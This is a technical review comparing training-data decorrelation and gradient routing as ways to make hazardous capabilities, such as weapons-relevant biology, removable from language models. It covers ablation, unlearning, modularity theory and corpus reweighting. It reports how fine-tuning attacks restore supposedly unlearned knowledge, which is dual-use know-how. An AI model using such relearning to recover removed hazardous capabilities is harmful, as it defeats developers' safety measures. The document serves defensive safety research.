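# Decorrelating training data versus gradient routing as ways to make a capability removable

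## Removing a capability by deleting part of a network

Capability removal means removing a particular skill or body of knowledge from a neural network while preserving its other abilities. The usual targets are dual-use. For example, the biology used to make vaccines overlaps with the biology used to make weapons, and a language model trained on a large sample of the web learns both. A developer can train the finished model to refuse dangerous questions, or screen its answers with a second model, but the knowledge stays in the network. These safeguards are easy to remove once the public can download the model, as Jin, Ma and colleagues note in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), which makes removing the knowledge itself more attractive.

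The most direct way to remove a capability from a network is to delete the part that holds the knowledge behind it, which only works if such a part exists. Two approaches try to create one during training. Data-level decorrelation changes the training data so that the unwanted capability is no longer correlated with wanted ones. Gradient routing leaves the data unchanged and restricts which parts of the network each example can update.

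A neural network consists of units, or neurons, each of which combines its inputs into a single number and passes it on. The strengths of the connections between units are the network's parameters, or weights. The network is trained on batches of examples. Each batch produces a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error on those examples. Normally every example can affect every parameter.

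Research on removing capabilities divides training data into forget data, which teaches the capability to be removed, and retain data, which teaches what the model should keep. In one experiment, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) treated biology articles, 3.7 percent of the text, as forget data and the rest of English Wikipedia as retain data. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) used children's stories and treated any that mentioned a forest, a tree or a woodland as forget data. These stand-ins for dangerous capabilities are harmless and easy to label. Weapons-relevant biology has a much less clear boundary than stories that mention trees, which is a reason to interpret the results cautiously.

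Deletion itself is simple. Ablation means setting the chosen parameters to zero after training, so that they contribute nothing to the output.

### Why deletion fails in an ordinary network

One way to remove a capability is to train a model normally, find the neurons that respond most to the unwanted topic, and zero them. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested this on small language models that they had fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower task) to pick out the names of people, places and organisations. They ranked the neurons by their response to place names and zeroed the top half. In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the F1 score on the whole task, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. This was a drop of 96 percent, and the score on place names alone fell by about 95 percent, so the damage was not selective. Two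 passes through the training data then brought the overall score back to 0.915. The concept had moved into earlier layers, often into neurons that had previously responded to something similar. This was a harsh test, because zeroing half a network is a blunt operation and the retraining data contained plenty of place names, but the deletion still damaged other abilities and was undone by retraining.

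A toy example shows how a single deletion can fail in both ways. The data varies in two underlying quantities, called source variables: s₁, how technical a passage is, and s₂, how hazardous it is. One network might represent them in two units, A = s₁ and B = s₂. Each unit responds to only one source variable, which makes it modular in the sense used in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024). Zeroing B removes the hazard signal and leaves the technical signal unchanged.

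Another network might carry the same information as C = s₁ + s₂ and D = s₁ − s₂. These units are called mixed-selective because each responds to both variables. This code works just as well while the network is whole, since later layers can compute s₁ as (C + D)/2 and s₂ as (C − D)/2. But if D is set to zero, both formulas give (s₁ + s₂)/2, so the network has a corrupted reading of how technical the passage is and still has a partial reading of how hazardous it is. Zeroing C instead causes the same problem.

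Forget and retain knowledge are called entangled when they share representations, like C and D, or share parameters. Some entanglement results from how training happened to arrange the knowledge, and a different arrangement could avoid it. Some may come from the subject matter, and no training method can remove that part. Cloud and colleagues observe that biological knowledge includes much of what a weapon-maker would need, and they concede that removing one capability may necessarily harm another that depends on the same knowledge.

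Experiments provide evidence that ordinary training produces entanglement. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained models on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times each, then tried to delete the neurons that had memorised the repeated ones. When they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories, the better of their two methods for finding neurons removed the memorised material well. With plain stories, removal worked less well and did more damage to the model's general language ability. They attribute this to memorisation of fluent prose using the same parts of the network that produce fluent prose. They also prove, for a simplified linear network and under some assumptions, that gradient descent does not reach the solution that keeps the two separate.

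More precise methods help to some extent. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) reports that zeroing individual weights works much better than zeroing whole neurons, as expected if many neurons are mixed-selective. *CLUE* (2025) separates neurons that serve only the forget task from "conflict" neurons that also serve the wanted ability, and trains the conflict neurons on both objectives to protect that ability.

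Most removal methods, usually called machine unlearning, train the finished model further until it does badly on forget data, rather than deleting part of it. The main problem is that the effect may not last. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn during unlearning to suppress the target knowledge without erasing it, so later training can disturb the suppression and bring the knowledge back. Jin and colleagues applied Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a widely used method that scrambles a model's internal representations of forget data, to the Qwen3.5 language model. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, fell from 83.2 percent to 44.1 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens (words or pieces of words) then returned it to 78.3 percent.

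Perhaps these methods change the wrong weights. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built a test for this in *LACUNA* by writing the personal details of invented people into preselected weights in models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from reciting the details, but they targeted the weights imprecisely, and attacks brought the details back. When given the correct location, even a simple gradient-based method erased the details, and the erasure withstood attack. Knowing the location therefore helps a great deal when the knowledge is localized, as it was by design in these models. In an ordinary model, there may be no compact location to find.

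Not everyone accepts that ordinary training prevents clean removal. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, attribute failures of unlearning to updates that change overly general representations. They identify the directions of activity that are common across texts, exclude them, and compute the unlearning update from what remains. On hazardous facts in Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinarily trained model, they report a reduction in accuracy after attack more than 30 times that of the best rival unlearning method, with a thirtieth of the disruption. This comparison doesn't show how close the method comes to producing a model that never saw the facts, but it weakens the claim that a developer has to plan for removal before training starts.

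### What it means for two variables to go together

"No longer going together" can mean three things, and the difference matters when rearranging a corpus. Zero correlation means that technicality shows no overall straight-line trend, up or down, as hazard scores rise. Statistical independence is stricter, and means that knowing a passage's hazard score gives no information about its technicality. Rectangular support requires only that every combination of the variables' extreme values occur somewhere in the data, however rarely, so that on a plot of one score against the other, the corners of the rectangle are occupied.

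Three small corpora separate the ideas. Each passage has a hazard score and a technicality score between −1 and 1, written in that order.

| Corpus | Zero correlation | Independence | Rectangular support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | yes | yes | yes |
| 49% (1, 1), 49% (−1, −1), 1% (1, −1), 1% (−1, 1) | no: correlation 0.96 | no | yes |
| Equal shares of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) | yes | no | no |

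In the middle corpus, hazardous passages are almost always technical, but a few are plainly written and a few harmless passages are technical, so every combination appears. Dorrell and colleagues find that, in the networks they study, whether modular units form depends more on the range of combinations than on independence. If that held for language models, a developer might only need to add rare combinations to a corpus, rather than balance all of it.

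### Changing the examples or changing the updates

Data-level decorrelation resamples, reweights or adds examples to the corpus. The hazardous passages stay in training, and every example still updates every parameter, but the procedure changes what other content the hazardous passages tend to appear with. The hope is that the network will then learn to represent hazard in separate units because doing so is efficient. The procedure does not determine which units those will be, so the developer has to find them afterwards, and the *LACUNA* results suggest that current methods are weak at locating things in a trained network.

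Gradient routing controls which parameters each training example updates. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of the network for forget data. During training, a mask blocks the gradient from each labelled forget example everywhere else, so only the reserved parameters learn from it. After training, the developer ablates those parameters. The method needs labels to decide which examples to mask, although there is evidence that the reserved parameters also absorb some unlabelled forget data.

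Data filtering, the standard alternative, leaves labelled forget data out of training. Cloud and colleagues call it a gold standard for unlearning, and experiments on gradient routing generally compare their results against it. Unlike the other two approaches, filtering gives the developer no part to delete and no version of the model that keeps the capability for, say, a vetted vaccine laboratory. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that a developer who wants to offer several combinations of capabilities must train a separate filtered model for each. Their form of gradient routing covered five combinations in one training run. Training one filtered model and fine-tuning copies of it on the missing material takes less compute than training each model separately. However, the developer must still run several models, and Shilov and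 colleagues cite evidence that knowledge added late may not be learned as well as knowledge present throughout training.

The two approaches come from research communities that have had little contact. Dorrell and colleagues work on the theory of neural representation, with some attention to recordings from animal brains. They ask when single neurons come to represent single variables, and do not delete any part of a network. The gradient-routing studies come from AI safety and measure what a language model can still do after ablation. They use data filtering as their benchmark, and take their rival methods and most of their tests from research on machine unlearning. No published experiment appears to apply decorrelation and gradient routing to the same corpus and compare what remains after deletion, so any ranking of the two has to be inferred from work with different models, datasets and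 goals.

### Measuring what is left

Most of these experiments measure removal by loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss on a text is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower loss means better prediction. Forget loss and retain loss are the losses on forget data and retain data held back from training. A developer wants high forget loss and low retain loss. Either is easy to achieve alone, so the fair way to compare two methods is by their forget loss at equal retain loss.

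Raw losses are hard to interpret because cutting a loss from 10 to 9 takes far less training than cutting it from 3 to 2. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model, trained on all the data, needed to reach that loss. Ideally, the ratio is at least 1 on retained material and 0 on forgotten material. But when one theme was filtered out of a corpus of synthetic stories, the model trained on the rest still scored 0.65 on that theme, presumably because skill at other stories carries over.

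A high forget loss can also be misleading. Ablation may push the probabilities of the relevant tokens close to zero, perhaps below chance, producing a very large loss that a trivial adjustment could undo. Shilov and colleagues correct for this with logit calibration. After ablation, they fit one additive correction per vocabulary token, using both forget and retain data, and report the remaining loss.

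Calibration does not detect knowledge that is suppressed but still present. The relearning test does, by fine-tuning the model on forget data after removal and measuring how fast the capability returns. In the experiment by Cloud and colleagues with fully labelled stories, RMU produced the highest forget loss of any method, but retraining on 64 forget stories undid most of it. Shilov and colleagues counted the steps each model needed to return to the forget loss of a model trained on everything. After RMU, this took 50 steps, or about 13 million forget tokens, compared with 325 steps for a model trained without the articles labelled as biology.

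The second figure is needed to interpret the first. Any model can learn biology from enough biology text, so recovery is informative only if it is faster than in a model that never had the data. Results also depend on how much fine-tuning the tester allows. Roland and colleagues use about half a million tokens for each forgotten domain in their larger experiments, which they say represents an attacker with limited resources. A model that is worse overall may relearn slowly for that reason alone. To rule this out, Shilov and colleagues repeated their test with filtered models whose training they stopped early, when general performance matched that of the ablated model.

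## When the training data makes units separate

Zeroing a unit removes one thing cleanly only if the unit responds to just one source variable. Dorrell and colleagues work out when units respond this way in a network simple enough to solve exactly.

### Why mixing two variables can cost more energy

The network is a linear autoencoder. It encodes its input in the activity of a layer of neurons and then reconstructs the input from that activity, using only weighted sums and constants. The input here is the source variables themselves, such as a passage's technicality s₁ and its hazard s₂. Each neuron's activity is

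z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b,

where w₁ and w₂ are weights and b is a constant, the bias. A neuron with one nonzero weight is modular, and a neuron with two is mixed-selective.

Dorrell and colleagues require that no activity be negative and that the reconstruction be perfect. Among the networks that meet both requirements, they look for the one that uses the least energy, which they define as the average squared activity plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Biology motivates these choices, since a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate and both firing and synapses use energy. Machine learning has rough equivalents in the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, and in weight decay, which shrinks weights during training.

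Individual neurons matter because their activities must be nonnegative. Without this constraint, the mixed code from the earlier toy example, C = s₁ + s₂ and D = s₁ − s₂, would use exactly as much energy as separate units once rescaled, because rotating a set of activities doesn't change the sum of their squares. The constraint means each neuron needs a bias large enough to raise its lowest value to zero, and that lowest value depends on which combinations the data contains.

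Suppose both variables run from −1 to 1, average zero and are uncorrelated. A mixed neuron with both weights equal to 1 computes s₁ + s₂ + b. If even one passage scores −1 on both variables, the bias must be 2, whereas two modular neurons need a bias of 1 each. Each bias adds its square to the average energy, and the other terms are the same for both codes, so biases add 4 for the mixed neuron and 2 for the modular pair. Now suppose no passage scores low on both, and s₁ + s₂ never falls below −1. The mixed neuron then needs a bias of only 1, which adds 1 to the energy, compared with 2 for the modular pair, so mixing uses less energy.

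For a given strength of encoding, the decoding weights are smallest when the patterns of activity for different variables are at right angles, as they always are in a modular code. Mixing variables therefore can't make the weights smaller, so the value of λ has no effect on whether the optimum is modular.

In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) had already proved that statistical independence is enough to make units separate. If two variables are independent, their extremes must sometimes coincide, so a neuron that mixes them always needs the full bias. The proof assumes that the variables have equal variance and symmetric ranges. A second theorem covers networks that receive only a linear mixture of the variables. A correction to that theorem adds assumptions missing from the published statement, including that activity is a linear function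 of the variables.

They also trained small linear networks on mixtures of six independent variables. The networks developed separate units when all the constraints were present and mixed units when any one was missing. Deeper ReLU networks trained on nonlinearly distorted inputs had mixed units in their early layers and separate ones later.

Independence is a strong assumption for real data, though. Hazardous passages tend to be technical, for example, so a theory limited to independent variables doesn't predict what happens to them.

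### The exact condition

Dorrell and colleagues replace independence with a condition that applies to any dataset. First shift each variable so that its average is zero, and flip its sign if necessary so that its lowest value is no farther from zero than its highest. For two variables, the optimal network is modular if and only if, for every choice of nonzero w₁ and w₂,

(lowest value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)² + 2w₁w₂ × covariance > (w₁ × lowest s₁)² + (w₂ × lowest s₂)².

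The right side is the bias energy of two modular neurons. The left side is the bias energy of the mixed neuron that would replace them, plus a covariance term. That term is positive when the two contributions to the neuron tend to rise together, which makes its activity vary more widely, and negative when they tend to cancel. With more variables, both sides become sums over all of them. If even one choice of weights violates the inequality, the optimal network is at least partly mixed.

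Two small datasets show how little correlation settles by itself. Neither comes from the paper, but both follow from its inequality by arithmetic.

In the first, every passage sits at a corner, with both variables at 1 or −1. Each of the two corners where the variables agree has probability 0.45, and each of the other two has probability 0.05, so the correlation is 0.8. Because every corner occurs, the lowest value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ is −(|w₁| + |w₂|), and the left side exceeds the right by 2|w₁w₂| + 1.6w₁w₂. This difference is at least 0.4|w₁w₂|, which is always positive, so the optimum is modular. The difference equals 0.4|w₁w₂| when the weights have opposite signs. With weights of 1 and −1, for example, the left side is 2.4 and the right side is 2.

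The second dataset is the last of the three small corpora from earlier, with equal shares of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and zero correlation. When both weights are 1, the sum never falls below −1, so the left side is 1, the right side is 2, and the optimum is mixed. Zero correlation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for modular units.

The result is the same if we compare the total activity energy of the mixed pair C and D, with the biases they need, to that of two separate units that encode each variable just as strongly.

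| Dataset | Correlation | Energy of C and D | Energy of separate units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four corners, probabilities 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.8 | 12 | 8 |
| Four points on the axes, equally likely | 0 | 4 | 6 |

An equivalent version of the theorem turns the inequality into a picture. Plot the data and stretch a rubber band around it, which gives the convex hull. The optimum is modular if and only if the hull encloses a particular ellipse. If m₁ and m₂ are the variables' lowest values and c is their covariance, the ellipse consists of the points (y₁, y₂) that satisfy

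m₂²y₁² + 2c·y₁y₂ + m₁²y₂² = m₁²m₂² − c².

For any number of variables, the shape is given by yᵀF⁻¹y = 1, where the matrix F has the square of each variable's lowest value on its diagonal and the negated covariances everywhere else. If F has both positive and negative eigenvalues, the shape is unbounded, so no dataset can enclose it and some units must mix variables at the optimum.

For uncorrelated variables that run from −1 to 1, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The four points on the axes form a diamond whose edge passes through (0.5, 0.5), and the circle extends past it to about (0.71, 0.71). In the corner dataset, the correlation of 0.8 makes the ellipse narrow, with its long axis toward the rare corners, and it reaches about (0.95, −0.95). The corners at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are only just far enough out to contain it. If the rare passages were at (0.9, −0.9) and (−0.9, 0.9) instead,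 the left side of the inequality would be 1.60 at weights of 1 and −1, and the optimum would be mixed. Correlation doesn't cause mixing while the data includes the corners, but it greatly reduces how far the rare combinations can fall short of the extremes before mixing occurs.

If the data has rectangular support, meaning that every combination of values occurs, the optimum is modular no matter how rare some of them are. This corner condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the data can be missing part of a corner and still enclose the ellipse.

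Dorrell and colleagues write the corner condition for pairs of variables, which is enough for two variables but not for three. A calculation from their inequality shows this with four equally likely points: (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Every pair of variables has points at all four of its corners, but no point is low on all three variables. With all weights equal to 1, the left side of the inequality is 1 and the right side is 3, so the optimum is mixed. Only the joint condition, which they give as a paraphrase of the pairwise one, guarantees modular units. It is much harder to meet, because the number of corners doubles with each variable and reaches 1,024 with ten.

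### How rare a combination can be

Taken literally, the theorem means that a few examples can reorganise a network. Suppose technicality and hazard are yes-or-no variables, 20 percent of passages are technical, 5 percent are hazardous, and every hazardous passage is technical. A neuron that responds to technical but harmless passages, s₁ − s₂, is active on 15 percent of the data and has an energy of 0.15. Separate neurons for the two variables have an energy of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, so mixing uses less energy. Now suppose one passage in a thousand is hazardous but plainly written, with the overall shares unchanged. On that passage s₁ − s₂ equals −1, so the mixed neuron needs a bias of 1 on all the data, which raises its energy to about 1.45. All four combinations of the variables now occur, and the optimal network represents the variables in separate neurons.

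This abruptness depends on perfect reconstruction. A real network can reconstruct a rare example slightly wrong if that lowers the rest of its training loss. Dorrell and colleagues demonstrate this with four corner points, one of which has a probability of only 0.01. The network was modular when they penalised reconstruction errors heavily, but when they relaxed the penalty, it mixed the variables and reconstructed the data less accurately. They don't establish how common a combination has to be before it affects what a network learns, which is the number a developer would most want to know.

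### Cutting corners and adding correlation in trained networks

The theorem covers only linear networks at their optimum, so Dorrell and colleagues tested whether nonlinear networks trained in the ordinary way show the same pattern. They mainly compared removing data from the corners with making some combinations more common while keeping the corners. Both changes make the variables dependent, and the researchers measured total dependence on a common scale so they could compare the two at the same level. They scored modularity by how concentrated each neuron's information was on one variable, after accounting for information the variables share.

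In the simplest task, a network received a 9 × 9 image with one bright pixel and was trained to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. The network had one hidden layer of 25 ReLU neurons, with penalties on weights and activity. When the two variables were independent, separate groups of neurons encoded them. Removing examples from the corners of the data, where both variables take extreme values, increased mixing, meaning that more single neurons encoded both variables. Duplicating examples along the diagonal, where the two variables match, correlated the variables but caused less mixing at the same level of dependence. Removing examples along the diagonal caused no mixing.

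Two details of this experiment qualify the theory. Networks without the nonnegativity and energy constraints had mixed neurons even when the variables were independent, so the data alone did not produce the separation. Removing a single example from a corner also did not break modularity, though larger cuts did.

The pattern held in a nonlinear autoencoder for three variables and in a network trained on images from Isaac3D, a set of rendered scenes. For the images, Dorrell and colleagues used quantised latent autoencoding, which limits each internal variable to a few possible values and penalises weights heavily. The 12,288 images varied in six properties, and the network had 12 internal variables with ten values each. Removing data from the corners again reduced modularity more than adding correlation or removing data from the middle. This method has no nonnegativity constraint, so other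 pressures towards compact codes may behave similarly.

Recurrent networks, which carry activity forward from one time step to the next, provide a clearer test of rare combinations. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to track their own position and their displacement from a reward while moving through simulated rooms. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in others it was always at one of two fixed places. As the share of fixed rooms rose, position and reward became more strongly related, but the units stayed separate until every room was fixed. In another experiment, networks learned to imitate other networks whose internal states the experimenters controlled. Thinning out the corners of those states reduced modularity, though more slowly than removing them, so the frequency of a rare combination has some effect in practice.

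These experiments support the ranking of the two manipulations well, since it recurs across several tasks and architectures. But they tested small networks on tasks with a few known variables, so the experimenters could list every combination and decide exactly which to remove, which nobody can do for the topics in a large sample of the web.

### Separating variables when the data stays correlated

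Research on disentangled representations studies whether a learning method can separate variables that remain correlated in the training data. If methods could do this reliably, there would be less reason to change the data.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained 4,260 variational autoencoders for *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. These models compress an image into a few numbers, called latents, and their training objective treats the latents as independent. The images came from three standard collections of simple or robotic scenes, in which properties such as object size and viewing angle normally vary independently. The researchers resampled the images so that one pair of properties rose together and the others stayed independent. They compared six training methods, with six settings and five random starts for each.

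The correlated properties became entangled. In the Shapes3D collection, a score for how hard it was to separate object size from viewing angle averaged 0.08 without correlation, 0.13 with weak correlation, 0.26 with stronger correlation and 0.38 with the strongest. The typical score for the other pairs stayed between 0.08 and 0.09 at every level. The effect was smaller in the other two collections, where the score rose from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20. In strongly correlated cases, one latent typically followed the line along which both properties increased and another captured departures from that line, as with the mixed units C and D.

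Träuble and colleagues prove, under technical assumptions, that a model with independent latents can match the distribution of correlated data only if its latents are entangled. A perfectly separated model would generate two correlated properties as if they were unrelated. It would produce rare combinations too often, so it would fit the data less well.

This result seems to conflict with the finding that correlation alone does little harm. The data explain part of the difference. In the strongest setting, the sampling formula used by Träuble and colleagues made a corner image, with one property at its maximum and the other at its minimum, about four millionths as likely as an image on the diagonal, so the corners were practically missing. In the weakest correlated setting, the ratio was about 0.36, and there was little entanglement. But in the intermediate setting, the ratio was still about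 0.04, so the corners were rare but present, and the entanglement score was 0.26. Variational autoencoders also lack the nonnegativity constraint and add the assumption of independence, either of which could explain the remaining difference. The experiment did not vary range and correlation separately, so it cannot show which caused the entanglement.

A small amount of labelling removed much of the entanglement. Träuble and colleagues took 100 images with known values of the two correlated properties, fitted a linear regression that recovered those values from the two entangled latents, and replaced the latents with the predictions. In the most strongly correlated Shapes3D models, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Ten thousand labels reduced it only slightly further, to 0.15. Linear regression failed in some cases, for instance on properties with no natural order, such as colours.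 Training on pairs of images that differed in one property also helped, and often separated the properties perfectly despite the correlation.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) shows that forcing the parts of a representation to be independent loses information when the variables they represent are correlated. If hazard and technicality are related, an accurate record of one contains information about the other. Two parts that share no information therefore cannot both be accurate records, and at least one must lose information about its own variable.

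They propose conditional independence as the target, meaning that the part of the representation that encodes hazard should contain no information about the other parts beyond what the true hazard level implies. The representation can then reflect the correlation in the world without using one variable as a shortcut for predicting the other. They tested this on a linear problem in which a model estimates two variables from noisy measurements. The variables had a correlation of 0.8 in training and none in the test.

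| Training objective | Variance explained, correlated data | Variance explained, uncorrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Accuracy, with independent parts | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy, with conditionally independent parts | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The model trained only for accuracy used each variable to compensate for noise in the other, and it lost accuracy when the correlation disappeared. Forcing independence gave worse results on both kinds of data. Requiring conditional independence lowered accuracy by one percentage point on the correlated data and did not lower it when the correlation changed.

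Conditional independence also helped with photographs of faces, which Funke and colleagues sampled so that most men were smiling and most women were not. The model trained only for accuracy failed on 49 percent of the photographs of men who were not smiling, and the conditional version failed on 25 percent. Forcing unconditional independence seemed to work when the test photographs reversed the correlation, but it did poorly when they had the same correlation as the training data. The conditional method needs labels for the correlated attributes, although it still outperformed the alternatives when many labels were missing. It also handles only attributes with distinct categories, so a continuous hazard score would have to be divided into levels.

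This conflict between accuracy and independence disappears if the variables are independent in the training data, because two accurate records then share no information. That is a reason to change the data rather than the training objective, provided that someone can make the variables independent.

Rectangular support is a less demanding goal. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) allows the latents to be correlated and requires only that every combination of their values be possible, a condition called factorized support. This is slightly stronger than requiring the corners to be occupied, because it covers intermediate values too. In the paper's example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is possible, and a good representation should be able to encode it.

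They turn the idea into a training penalty. For each pair of latents, the procedure forms every combination of the values that occur in a batch of images. It finds the combination farthest from any actual image's code and adds that distance to the loss. Minimising the loss encourages the codes to fill the rectangle. Checking pairs keeps the computation manageable, but the example of the four points in three dimensions shows that filling every pairwise rectangle does not necessarily fill the whole box.

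Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models on the three image collections that Träuble and colleagues used. They scored disentanglement from 0 to 100 on test images without the training correlations. On Shapes3D, adding the penalty to a standard variational autoencoder raised the median score from 70.7 to 91.2 when no properties were correlated in training, and from 38.0 to 63.5 when one property was correlated with all the others. On the harder MPI3D collection, the median rose from 25.6 to 32.8 without correlations and from 11.8 to 16.1 with one property correlated with all the others.

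The improvement is consistent, which suggests that filling the range is a useful goal. But the scores with the penalty still fell sharply as correlations became more widespread. Träuble and colleagues also warn that a score averaged over all properties can hide entanglement in one pair, which is the problem that matters for removal. When Roth and colleagues correlated a single pair of properties very strongly, the standard model's score barely moved, from 70.7 to 71.6. A developer would therefore need to measure the forget capability against each neighbouring ability separately.

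### From idealized variables to units that someone can delete

These results don't carry over directly to language models. Language models are generally trained with weight decay but seldom with a penalty on activity, and the signals between their layers can be negative as well as positive. In the experiments by Whittington and colleagues, the separation disappeared when any one of the constraints was missing, so a developer who rearranged the data but kept the usual architecture and training might not get separate units at all. The form of the activity penalty also matters. Dorrell and colleagues extend the corner condition to other measures of activity, but with an L1 penalty, which penalizes total activity instead of squared activity, they can show only that a modular code does at least as well as a mixed one.

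The main theorem also assumes that the network receives each source variable directly. A language model receives words, and the same words can be evidence of both hazard and technicality. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the theory to inputs that are linear mixtures of the variables. If two variables affect the input in overlapping ways, the weight cost pushes their internal codes together. The optimum can then mix variables that the earlier condition would have separated, or separate variables that it would have mixed. The exact condition therefore depends on this overlap, and occupying the corners no longer guarantees separation. This is a problem for dangerous knowledge, which shares much of its vocabulary with related legitimate science.

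However, clean removal may not require modular neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) distinguishes specialised neurons from specialised subspaces, which are groups of directions in the space of a layer's activity. Different functions can occupy separate subspaces even when every neuron contributes to several of them, and the paper uses ablation to test whether a proposed subspace has a separate function. In the toy code, C and D are both mixed, but all the hazard information lies along the direction in which C rises as D falls. Removing only that direction would delete hazard and preserve technicality. If trained networks are often organised like this, counting modular neurons understates how much a developer could remove, though they would still have to find the right directions.

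The modularity theorem doesn't identify which units will carry a variable. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes neither the output nor the energy, so the data can't determine which position in the layer encodes hazard. A modular network can also spread one variable across several neurons. Whittington and colleagues point out that replacing a neuron with four copies, each with half the activity and half the outgoing weights, uses exactly the same energy. Zeroing one copy would leave the other three in place.

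Even when units are separate, they can look mixed if the analysis after training leaves out a correlated variable. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded one object. When they left one object out of the analysis, the neurons encoding it appeared to respond to both of the others. Someone searching a language model for a hazard unit could likewise leave out a correlated topic and conclude that a neuron mixes two subjects when it encodes only the omitted one.

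## Changing a real corpus to separate a capability

To apply this theory to a real corpus, a developer first has to decide which variables to separate from hazard. These are the features the model should still handle after the deletion, such as specialist vocabulary or the format of a laboratory protocol. The developer then sorts the documents by hazard and by each of these variables, producing a table in which each cell is one combination. Decorrelating the corpus means changing how much each cell contributes to training.

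Subsampling discards documents from crowded cells. Reweighting keeps every document but multiplies its loss by a weight, or changes how often the model sees it, which is equivalent on average. The remaining option is to write new documents for sparse or empty cells. Some of these can be counterfactuals, which are copies of existing documents with one variable changed, such as a hazardous protocol reworded without its jargon.

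### The labels each procedure needs

Subsampling and reweighting need each document labeled for hazard and for every variable the developer wants to separate from hazard. Gradient routing needs only the hazard label. Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of cells the documents are divided among. Hazard and ten other variables make 2,048 cells, so a corpus of a million documents would average fewer than 500 per cell, and most cells would have far fewer than the average.

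The labels in existing removal experiments are much simpler. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) sorted English Wikipedia articles with the site's own topic classifier. They used biology articles as forget data, put articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment in an "adjacent" group, and used everything else as retain data. These labels record an article's topic, but not how technical or dangerous it is. Wybitul and colleagues also suspect that the adjacent articles contain biology that the classifier didn't label.

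Writing new documents takes less labelling, because the writer already knows which cell each one belongs to. A developer who only wants every cell occupied could write a few documents for each, without labelling the existing corpus for the other variables. Checking first which cells are empty is harder, because a sample can miss a rare cell. If a random sample of 3,000 documents contains none from a particular cell, then at 95 percent confidence that cell could still hold about one document in a thousand, or a thousand documents in a corpus of a million.

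Hazardous material in plain language is probably scarce in the corpus, and writing more of it means producing dangerous instructions that a layperson can follow. Harmless text with specialist vocabulary is much safer to add, and textbooks and journals already contain plenty of it.

### A corpus of 1,000 documents

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 correctly labelled documents, of which 100 are hazardous and 900 are harmless. Specialist vocabulary appears in 90 of the hazardous documents and 100 of the harmless ones, so the correlation between hazard and vocabulary is 0.60. Nearly half of the documents with specialist vocabulary are hazardous, compared with about 1 percent of the rest.

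One way to remove the correlation is to give each cell the same total weight, 250. Each document then gets 250 divided by the number of documents in its cell, which makes the four weights 2.8, 25, 2.5 and 0.31. The cost shows up in the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights),

which is the number of equally weighted documents that would give an average with the same amount of noise. Here it is 1,000² ÷ 7,648, or about 131. The ten plain hazardous documents account for 82 percent of the denominator.

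Independence doesn't require equal cells. The developer could instead keep the overall shares, with 10 percent of the weight on hazardous documents and 19 percent on specialist ones, and set each cell's share of the weight to the product of its two overall shares. The largest weight on any document is then 8.1, and the effective sample size is about 619. The table compares these options with two others. Its entries are numbers of documents, or total weights where the developer reweights. Every row except the top one has zero correlation.

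| Change | Hazardous, specialist | Hazardous, plain | Harmless, specialist | Harmless, plain | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Reweight to equal cells | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 131 |
| Reweight, keeping overall shares | 19 | 81 | 171 | 729 | 619 |
| Subsample to equal cells | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Write 710 plain hazardous documents | 90 | 720 | 100 | 800 | 1,710 |

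Subsampling to equal cells discards 96 percent of the corpus. A developer could keep 911 documents by discarding only from the hazardous specialist cell, but this would leave one of that cell's 90 documents, which is close to filtering. Writing enough plain hazardous documents to remove the correlation would make almost half the corpus hazardous. Adding harmless specialist documents would also work, but would take 7,100 of them.

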